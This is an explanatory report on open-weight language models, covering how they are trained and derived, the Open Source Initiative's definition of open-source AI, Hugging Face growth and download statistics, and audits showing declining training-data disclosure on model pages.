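# The growth of open-weight AI models and the lack of information about how they were trained

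## What open weights are and what their developers can withhold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and many smaller developers release open-weight language models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only as an online service, so customers can use them but can't download the weights. Most open-weight models are on a model hub, a public website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, has more than three million public models of all types, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page, which summarizes the company's autumn report. Each entry on a hub is a repository, which may hold a new model, a copy of an existing one or a converted version.

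Whatever the licence, a developer can publish a model's weights and keep private the training data, the training methods and the amount of computing used. Its training disclosure is the information it does publish about these, which can range from the complete dataset to a single line on a web page.

### How training produces a model, and how one model becomes many

To run a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them to numbers, and passes the numbers through a stack of layers that multiply and add. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights in 64 layers.

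The weights usually start out random. In pretraining, the training program takes a stretch of text, computes the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and shifts each weight a little to make that token more probable. In symbols, if L = −log p(next token | preceding tokens), each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

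Later training stages adjust the same weights using other material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a model family from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" then uses 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question-answering, and a further stage uses long documents. Post-training turns the result into an assistant, using first example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good attempts.

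Anyone with the weights can modify the model. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources, because the trainer freezes the original weights and learns a small set of extra ones that users load on top. Merging combines the weights of several models of the same shape, for instance by averaging them. Ai2 merged two parallel midtraining runs when it made Olmo 3. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company stored most of the larger model's 116.8 billion weights at 4.25 bits each. The resulting file is 60.8 GiB and the model fits on one 80 GB processor, whereas storing the weights at 16 bits each would have taken about 234 GB.

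The product of any of these steps is a derivative, and the model it was made from is its base model. Developers also use "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. Derivatives and copies accumulate quickly on hubs. For example, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* is a separate repository that holds Qwen's model at 8-bit precision.

A derivative model's lineage is the chain of base models behind it. If information about the first model in a lineage is missing, it is also missing for every model derived from it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists several lineages. In one, a team at Hugging Face fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model by the French company Mistral, and then built Zephyr-7B from the fine-tuned version. Even if the Hugging Face team documented every step it took, a reader would still not know what text Mistral had used for pretraining.

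### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Version 1.0 was still current in November 2026, when the organisation was discussing its future in a series of meetings, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

Under this definition, users of an open-source model are free to use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative lists what a developer must supply to make those freedoms practical: the software that built the dataset, the software that trained the model, the parameters, and all the training data that the developer may legally share. The data requirement, called "data information", means that the developer must describe the data in enough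 detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, according to All Things Open, an open-source news site.

What that means depends on the legal status of the data. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. They must say exactly where to find public data, which others can inspect while it stays online, and obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. They may withhold data that they cannot share, such as medical records, but must describe what it is and how they collected it. With that description, a hospital should be able to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative's staff sometimes state the rule less strictly. Steen-James (2026), in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, accepts either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it.

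Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports critics' view that a model is open-source only if all its data is public, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or check it. The Initiative answers in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that anyone who distributes a large dataset across borders runs into privacy law, copyright, database rights and trade secrets. European law, for instance, has exceptions that allow developers to train on copyrighted text but not to redistribute it. Requiring full release would limit open-source AI to small datasets.

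Studying a model takes more than its weights and fine-tuning code, and most of the difficulties in tracking and governing open-weight models are difficulties in studying them. The objection from the opposite side, that weights and fine-tuning code should be enough, is fair when the goal is to modify a model, because people do that by working on its weights, and retraining from scratch is far more expensive.

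While drafting the definition, the Initiative's volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative says that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual models.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) sorts current releases by their licence terms. Qwen's models and gpt-oss carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Moonshot requires large companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Both kinds of licence govern what users may do with the weights, but neither obliges the developer to explain how it made them.

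### A fully open release beside a weights-only release

Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B, two models of similar size, are good examples of its two ends. Ai2 released Olmo 3 with everything it used to make the model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the comparison uses the model card, the page of documentation attached to a repository. OpenAI also calls its longer document on gpt-oss a model card. A checkpoint in the table is a snapshot of the weights from partway through training.

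| Item | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen3.8-27B (model card) |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes, in detail |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | No, post-trained model only |
| Pretraining data | The tokens used, plus a source pool of 9 trillion tokens | None |
| Amount of pretraining data | About 5.5 trillion tokens | Not stated |
| Post-training data | Datasets for each stage | None |
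| Code | For data processing, training and evaluation | For running the model |
| Training logs | Yes | No |
| Computing used | About 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors | Not stated |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, with evaluation code | Yes, 25 benchmarks with notes on set-up |

Qwen's model card has one entry on training, "Pre-training & Post-training". Olmo 3 goes beyond the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI by including intermediate checkpoints, which the Initiative considers nice to have but does not require. On 30 November 2026, Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, also released five small models with their data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (*Introducing Olmicro*).

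Most well-known releases fall between the two columns. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code. Moonshot described how it collected the training data but did not release the datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Lambert's example of a middle case is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for which NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases included a complete data recipe.

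### What a developer could disclose

The items a developer can publish or withhold fall into six groups, and each helps answer a question that outsiders could not answer without it. Standards bodies have created ways to record such information. For example, SPDX, a common format for software documentation, has a field called *informationAboutTraining* that covers data sources, preprocessing, training techniques and evaluation metrics.

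A list of data sources is of limited use without their proportions. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) says that sampling every part of its Japanese developers' collection at the same rate would give a mixture of 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. After trial runs on small models, the developers sampled Japanese web text at four times the rate of Chinese and Korean web text, and curated sources such as books, papers and code at eight times that rate. A list of sources would not show this change. The data recipe can have a large effect on scores. For the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens under an old data recipe and again under a new one. The new recipe produced higher scores on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gain in English coding. Without the recipe, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model beats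 its predecessor because of its data or its design.

Developers who disclose some of their training data withhold different details. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets, which anyone can inspect, but the developers say their list of sources is incomplete. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives percentages by language and category for each stage of pretraining, which is more than most developers give, but a category such as "academic papers" does not show which papers were used.

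Filtering matters most for safety. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's pretraining data, using filters it had built for an earlier model. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, outsiders need to know whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained to refuse, because fine-tuning can remove a refusal far more easily than it can supply missing knowledge.

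Much training text now comes from other models, and training on it is called distillation. The mixture in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 19 categories, including synthetic question-and-answer text on code and science. Such text raises the questions of which model wrote it and whether the new model acquired a skill or copied a stronger model's answers. Ai2 excluded distilled models when it compared Olmicro's scores with the computing that went into rival models, presumably because some of the work behind distilled models was done elsewhere.

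Knowing what happened at each stage of training helps researchers work out where a model's ability came from. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open experiments on reinforcement learning start from models whose pretraining and midtraining data are undisclosed. If the midtraining data included the test questions, spurious rewards can raise the score as much as correct ones, and the experimenter cannot tell whether reinforcement learning taught the model anything.

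Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3 32B, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ operations. For Qwen3.8-27B, N is public but the model card doesn't give D, so the formula can't be used. OpenAI gives D for gpt-oss only as "trillions of tokens", but it also reports that the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. Readers can estimate compute from that figure by guessing what fraction of their peak speed the processors reached. Readers need to know training compute to tell whether a developer found a better method or used more compute. Ai2 could include only models with published token counts in its Olmicro comparison.

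The last group is the tests that the developer ran. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Static benchmarks consist of fixed questions that the model answers once each. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which Qwen reports a score of 89.2. Agent benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, require the model to work through many steps with tools. None of the 25 benchmarks on Qwen's card is a safety test, so a reader cannot learn from the card whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities or what it found. OpenAI did report looking for them. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

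Training data also affects benchmark scores. If the data contains benchmark questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination, the model can score well from memory. Critics alleged that this happened with Meta's Llama 4, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Someone with the full dataset could search it for the questions, and Ai2 publishes a tool for doing so. Without the data, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

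### Why having the weights does not reveal the data

A model's weights are far too small to contain its training data. Olmo 3 32B trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 for every parameter. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 64 gigabytes. At roughly four characters per token, 5.5 trillion tokens of English take up about 22 terabytes, more than 300 times as much.

Size is only part of the reason that a model's weights don't reveal how it was trained. Each training step makes a small change to the same set of numbers, so a finished weight is its starting value plus the sum of those changes. The individual changes cannot be recovered from the sum, because many different datasets could produce nearly the same weights. The weights also have no labels for source, date or training stage. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because its answer about its own training is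 also a prediction of likely text.

Models can reproduce some passages word for word. When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that it was not. Researchers who want to know how memorisation works need the data itself. Steen-James describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model learn and forget it. The experiment depended on Ai2 having released both the dataset and the checkpoints.

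### Undocumented, unevaluated and unused

Complaints about model hubs often treat three different problems as one. A model is undocumented if its developer has not explained how it was made, unevaluated if nobody has published a score for it, and unused if hardly anyone runs it. Evaluation coverage is the share of a stated set of models that has a published score on a stated benchmark.

Qwen3.8-27B's model card has almost no information about training, but the model has scores on 25 benchmarks and received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to a count relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. A quantized copy of a popular model can have many users but no scores of its own, because the figures people quote for it belong to the original. A student's fine-tuned model might be thoroughly documented but never used by anyone else.

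In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers who work with open models, 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources as a challenge, and 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models. The 17% figure is weak evidence of how many developers find training disclosure lacking, because that category also covers tutorials. The number of empty model cards is also a weak measure of risk, because one popular model with an undisclosed history may be used more than many thousands of abandoned repositories combined.

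## Platform records of how many models are released

Hugging Face's count of public models, which covers every type from chatbots to image classifiers, is the simplest measure of how fast open-weight AI is growing. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the hub passed one million models in late 2024, more than 1,000 days after its records begin in March 2022, and took another 335 days to reach two million. The count then rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and July 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The autumn report put the total above three million by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

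The growth is fast, but it doesn't seem to be speeding up. A million models in 335 days is about 3,000 a day. From January to July 2026 the hub gained about 2,500 a day, net of deletions, so AI World's description of the curve as exponential doesn't fit 2026. The milestone dates are also only approximate. A thousand days from March 2022 ends in late November 2024, and another 335 days puts the second million no earlier than late October 2025. The hub would then have needed 430,000 more models in about two months to reach 2.43 million in January. AI World and Hugging Face probably count models slightly differently. The records don't show how growth changed before 2022 because, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) notes, the hub gives every older model the same creation date, 2 March 2022.

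According to the autumn report, the platform gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, including datasets and Spaces (small applications that users run on the site) as well as models. At the pace of January to July, about 750,000 of them would be models.

None of these totals separates out language models. When Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models in 2025, text generation was the most common task label. But that ranking doesn't show what share of all models on the hub generate text, because it excludes repositories with no label. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, avoid this problem by hand-picking about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search.

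Lambert and Brand name ModelScope, a Chinese hub, as another channel besides Hugging Face that can carry meaningful traffic. Adding the two hubs' model counts would not give a world total, because developers such as Qwen post the same models on both.

### What a repository count measures

In a repository count, a converted copy of a model counts as much as the original. Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of every public model on the hub and used it to draw family trees showing how the copies relate to the originals. The trees rely mainly on a tag in which the uploader names the base model and specifies whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge.

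IBM's Granite 3.1 is one of the smaller examples. Its tree has 147 repositories, including IBM's base model. Eighteen of the others derive directly from the base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized copies. The remaining 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes. The tree therefore counts as 147 models if every repository is included, or as one if only the model at its root is.

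The accuracy of the trees depends on the tags. If an uploader fine-tunes a model and doesn't name the base model, the result looks like an original, so a count of apparent originals will be too high.

Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely derivatives resemble their parents. They converted each model's metadata into a list of term weights, in which rarer terms count for more, and compared the lists by the angle between them. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, and two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. The changes therefore tend to go in the same direction. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms, so an uploader may not have had the right to grant the licence listed. Language tags drift from many languages to English alone. Model cards get shorter and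 rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so the pages of models further down a family tree are likely to explain less.

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives, but estimates of the number depend heavily on how they are counted. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 by lineage, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The summer report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. The autumn figure was more than 170,000. The lineage counts are consistent if the spring figure dates from around the start of the year, since 38,000 additions over seven months is about 180 a day. Comparing the spring tag-based figure with the summer count would wrongly suggest that the Qwen family had shrunk, because the two were counted differently.

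Many of these derivatives involved no training. GGUF is a file format for running models, usually quantized ones, on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp. Community members uploaded most of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models that were on the hub in the summer, and Qwen itself published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If the derivative count includes all of these conversions, they make up about 19% of it. Repositories that declare the GGUF library grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while all model repositories grew by 21.5%. This suggests that repackaging is growing much faster than training, though some of the increase may come from uploaders who added the label to older repositories.

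Lambert and Brand try to remove this kind of copy. They count a derivative only if its base is on their list and it has more than five lifetime downloads, and they exclude GGUF files and files in MLX, Apple's equivalent. Under that rule, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Format conversions alone therefore don't explain Qwen's lead. But Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that had enough downloads to pass the filter.

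In September 2026, clients that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, according to 凤凰网. That share would include carefully trained models that people asked a coding assistant to upload, so it doesn't measure spam. But with agents, creating a repository takes less human effort than it used to, so the total number of repositories is a poorer guide to how much development is happening.

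Editors also compile much smaller lists. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index connected to Lambert's newsletter, had 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026, or about one for every 3,700 repositories on Hugging Face. Its editors had picked them in 24 batches. Besides language models, the list includes image generators and a Google model that forecasts time series. It is a better guide than Hugging Face's total to how many releases a specialist would want documented, but because it covers notable new releases, it can miss an old or technically dull model that a great many people use.

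### How concentrated the downloads are

The spring report found that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the hub, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The summer report found that 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000 in July, accounted for 99.2%. The two figures are compatible because they measure the download shares of different-sized groups. If the distribution of downloads barely changed between the reports, the top 200 received about half of all downloads, the next 44,000 received nearly all the rest, and the remaining 2.9 million shared 0.8%.

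The figures for rarely downloaded models are harder to reconcile. About half of all models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads according to the spring report, but 85.6% did according to the summer report. Growth of the hub can't explain the difference, because the number of models with at least 200 downloads would have fallen from about a million (half of two million) to about 426,000 (14.4% of 2.96 million). Lifetime totals don't go down, so unless more than half a million of those models disappeared from the hub within months, the two reports counted differently. The spring report doesn't explain its method, which may have left out models with no downloads or measured downloads differently. The summer figure is better to quote for the hub as a whole because it is later and comes with a stated total.

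The ranking of models by downloads depends on whether it covers all types or only language models. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model used in search, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That is about three-quarters of the 2.04 billion total for the leading language models that Lambert and Brand tracked between November 2023 and March 2026.

The same filter explains why the figures on model size differ. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads on the hub, and those above 100 billion have 1%. In Lambert and Brand's sample, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are the largest group, with 33.8% of downloads, and all models below 10 billion together have about 75%. People mostly download small models in both samples, but the 83% figure mainly describes embedding models, classifiers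 and similar tools, so it is weak evidence of which chatbots people run.

Users of the hub can "like" a model, but only one of the 25 most liked models is also among the 25 most downloaded. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none were released in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 60 downloads for every like, whereas all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 300,000. Likes come in the weeks after a release, while downloads build up when companies put a model into software that fetches it repeatedly.

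Because downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, missing documentation can be studied by hand-checking a few thousand model cards, which would cover most downloads. Checking all three million by hand would not be feasible. The dataset behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, includes manual annotations of models' transparency and documentation.

### Who releases the models

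Chinese companies have increased their releases sharply. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the platform in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eightfold to ninefold. Chinese laboratories also publish the largest models. Their biggest release in each of the first seven months of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion.

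Downloads have followed. Lambert and Brand assign each tracked model to a region by its developer's headquarters:

| Region | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China's share of the March 2026 total is 56%. The spring report's figure of 41% covers a single year and models of every type, so the two don't conflict.

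The growth rates are somewhat uncertain because the counting method changed. Lambert and Brand removed outliers from each model's daily downloads for the period up to July 2025, but used unfiltered counts from August 2025 on. A filter of this kind removes days with counts above Q3 + 2.5(Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the daily counts. China overtook the United States at almost exactly the time the method changed, and its lead then grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads. Bursts of automated traffic that the filter would have removed may account for part of that lead. The shift toward Chinese models is more certain than its size, because it also appears in an independent source. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies hosting models, Chinese models' share of the text processed by open models rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in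 14 months.

In the United States, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each released more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Many of these are versions optimized for the companies' own chips. AMD uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original model above 100 billion parameters. Most American releases of that size are Chinese models that have been fine-tuned, quantized, converted or otherwise adapted. Exceptions include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. A count of large models by country therefore includes some pretraining runs twice, once under China and once under the United States. Anything the Chinese developer did not disclose about training the original model is also missing for the American versions.

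American companies are also less consistent about licences, the simplest item of documentation. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that appeared in 2026, 81% carry one of two standard permissive licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT. Among American models of that size, 29% carry one of these licences, 41% have custom terms, and 30% have no clearly stated licence.

By 2025, independent developers accounted for about as many model downloads as companies. Hugging Face, citing Longpre and colleagues, reports that companies' share fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while the share of independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% to 39% and at times exceeded half. Many of these developers quantize and redistribute base models. Unsloth, the community account behind the 8-bit Qwen copy, ranks third as a source of derivatives in the summer report, after Qwen and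 Google.

The intermediaries who convert model files decide which versions most people can run on their own computers. They are poorly placed to fill gaps in training disclosure, because converting a file requires only the weights. Users who download a converted copy see the intermediary's page rather than the original developer's.

### What downloads leave out, and who owns the records

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model file from its servers, so its counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times a day without anyone using its output. A company that downloads a model once, stores it on its own servers and offers it to millions of customers adds only one download. The count also excludes use of copies that cloud providers keep on their own servers.

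Models with similar hosted use can have very different download counts. On Artifacts Hub in September 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 761,400 downloads in the previous 30 days, more than a hundred times the 6,400 for Tencent's Hy4 preview. Yet the two handled almost the same amount of text on OpenRouter, at 1.8 trillion and 1.9 trillion tokens a day. This is an extreme case, because both models had come out only in late August and people are least likely to run models this large at home. Lambert and Brand find that across the leading models, the available measures of usage correlate strongly with downloads. Download counts are a reasonable way to compare broad groups of models over long periods, but a poor way to decide whether a particular new model has enough users to need a safety test.

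Nearly all these figures come from Hugging Face, which benefits when the hub looks large and busy. It may soon belong to Nvidia, which would have more at stake. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company for about $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Engadget reported Nvidia's confirmation the same day (Shanklin, 2026, *NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*), and China Daily published Xinhua's report (*Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93b*, 2026).

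Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. Even so, the purchase would give Nvidia control of records that compare it with its rivals. Nvidia is one of the most prolific publishers on the hub, and Hugging Face's reports also track whose chips developers train on. In the autumn report, 41.6% of the leading models were trained on Nvidia hardware, and about half had no information on training hardware. Among the models with this information, Nvidia's share was above 80%.

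Outsiders can check the current counts as long as the hub's public interface stays open. Laufer and colleagues used it to gather their 1.86 million records, and Lambert and Brand have run their own daily collection since July 2025. Past downloads are harder to verify because the site doesn't show how a model's total has changed over time, so Lambert and Brand had to ask Hugging Face's staff for figures from the months before July 2025.

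## Audits of model pages for training information

Researchers measure how many open-weight models come with an account of their training by collecting model pages and recording the training information they contain. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, is the audit covering the longest period, with five years of Hugging Face downloads. Models with named, public training data received 79.3% of downloads up to the end of 2022 and 39.8% in 2025.

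### Disclosure weighted by downloads

Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal logs for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million then on the hub, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

The hub's metadata often omits the training data, so the disclosure figures come from a smaller sample of models whose pages people read by hand. The sample covers the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Popular models tend to stay popular for many weeks, so it contains 2,875 different models rather than 53,000. The models in the sample account for 49.6% of downloads.

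Four annotators with backgrounds in computer science read each model's card and, where necessary, its paper and code. They chose one of four labels for the training data:

- **Not disclosed:** the developer gives no information about the datasets.
- **Partially disclosed, unavailable:** the developer gives only a general description, such as "web data".
- **Disclosed, unavailable:** the developer lists the sources in detail, but they are proprietary.
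- **Disclosed, available:** the developer names the datasets, and all the main ones are public.

Each model then counts in proportion to its downloads. The figures cover models of every type.

| Share of downloads | 2022 and before | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed, unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
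| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Remainder | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The remainder is presumably labeled "partially disclosed". The paper's table omits that label because it lists only attributes whose share in 2025 differed from earlier years by a statistically significant amount.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that in 2025 downloads of open-weight models without data disclosure overtook downloads of open-source models for the first time (43.1% against 39.8%). Their test for open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the code for training and for building the dataset. The annotators did not check for that code under this heading. The definition does allow developers to withhold some data if they describe it well enough. The share of downloads that went to models meeting the Initiative's definition is therefore unknown,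 but it is probably below 39.8%, since developers publish training code less often than they name a dataset.

Weighting by downloads is a good way to measure how well documented the models in use are. It is less useful for measuring whether developers have become more secretive, because the figure can change when users switch models, even if no developer changes its practices.

### What the coding rule does to derivatives

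For a derivative, the annotators considered only the data its maker had added. Under their instructions, for example, a model derived from Google's BERT, an early language model, is labeled "not disclosed" if its page mentions no additional data, even though BERT's training data is public.

The rule makes sense for fine-tuning, which uses new data that the uploader could have named. But quantization usually involves no further training. If someone quantized Olmo 3 and uploaded the copy without comment, the copy would count as "not disclosed" under the rule, even though Ai2 has published the original's training data.

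Suppose that of 100 downloads in one year, 80 are of models with public data and 20 are of models with undisclosed data, so measured disclosure is 80%. The next year, people download the same models in the same proportions, but half of the downloads are quantized copies, which all count as "not disclosed". Only 40 downloads are now of originals with public data, so measured disclosure falls to 40%, although every developer published as much as before.

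In general, if q is the share of downloads going to copies that add no data, and d is the disclosure rate among everything else, then

measured disclosure = (1 − q) × d.

Copies alone could explain the fall from 79.3% to 39.8% only if q rose from zero to about 50%. The same paper reports that quantized models made up 0.0% of downloads up to 2022 and 12.2% in 2025. Even if all of those quantized copies had base models with public data, relabelling them would raise the 2025 figure only to 52.0%, so quantization can account for at most 12 points of a fall of almost 40. It also can't explain the largest single drop, from 79.3% to 58.5% in 2023, because quantized models made up only 1.1% of downloads that year.

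The 12.2% may miss some copies, since not every converted file is quantized. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22% of downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025. That share covers a different set of downloads, so it can't directly replace the 12.2% in the calculation. Even if it could, and every repackaged model had a fully documented base, the corrected figure would be about 62%, still well below 79.3%.

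Other changes in what people download probably matter more. Text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for search and classification, fell from 76.8% of downloads up to 2022 to 43.4% in 2023 and 32.8% in 2025. Diffusion-based image generators rose from 0.1% up to 2022 to 20.0% in 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion. Companies' share of downloads also shrank as individual users' share grew. If text encoders generally had public data and the models that replaced them didn't, disclosure would fall even without any developer changing its policy.

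The coding rule can also overstate disclosure. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tune of a fine-tune of Mistral-7B, whose pretraining data is undisclosed. Zephyr-7B would still count as "disclosed, available" if its makers named public datasets for their own step. The share of downloads that went to models with public data at every step of their lineage could therefore be lower than 39.8%.

Old models may also inflate the 2025 figure, because automated tests, such as those of the program vLLM, keep downloading some of them. Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads of models less than a year old in their market-share charts, but they do not say whether they did so for the disclosure figures. If they didn't, and the older models are better documented, disclosure among recent models is lower than 39.8%.

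Readers can't separate a decline in disclosure from a change in the mix of models using the published tables, which give the share of downloads for each disclosure label and each training method, but not the disclosure rate among original models alone. The annotators recorded the disclosure label and training method of every model in the hand-read sample, so anyone with the individual annotations could separate the two, either by removing the derivatives or by giving each copy its base model's label. The share of downloads with public data fell by far more than quantization can explain, but how much of the rest of the decline came from developers publishing less is still unknown.

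### How many models have a card

Model cards became more common while disclosure fell. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected every model card on Hugging Face in July 2022. Of 55,280 models, 21,902 (39.6%) had a non-empty card. By 2025, Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67.04% of 1.86 million models.

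The two trends are compatible because a card can be nearly empty. The median card in 2025 had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. The longest had more than 18 million characters, so the average of 436 words doesn't reflect a typical card. A repository can also have a card made from a template or generated automatically, without its uploader writing anything about training.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498. They also searched the cards for words from a list of AI risks by the US standards agency NIST. They counted 376 models with safety-related fields, 425 with an explicit licence and 106 with an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with a model.

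None of these counts measures training disclosure. The 99.6% is the share of popular models with a page of some kind, so Qwen3.8-27B's page would count even though it has only one entry on training. Keyword searches can also overstate safety information, because they can count a warning the same way as a detailed test report. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested.

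Their paper discusses one kind of missing training information. Developers often train on text or feedback from other models but rarely disclose this in any standard form. Someone building on such a model can't tell whether its way of refusing requests came from its own developer or from the model that supplied the training text. This observation comes from reading the cards, and the paper gives no figure for it.

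### How many models name a training dataset

A more direct test is whether the developer has named any dataset. An early study of this, Pepe and colleagues' *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, appeared in April 2024, before Hugging Face reached one million models. It found only limited information about models' datasets, biases and licenses, according to Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026).

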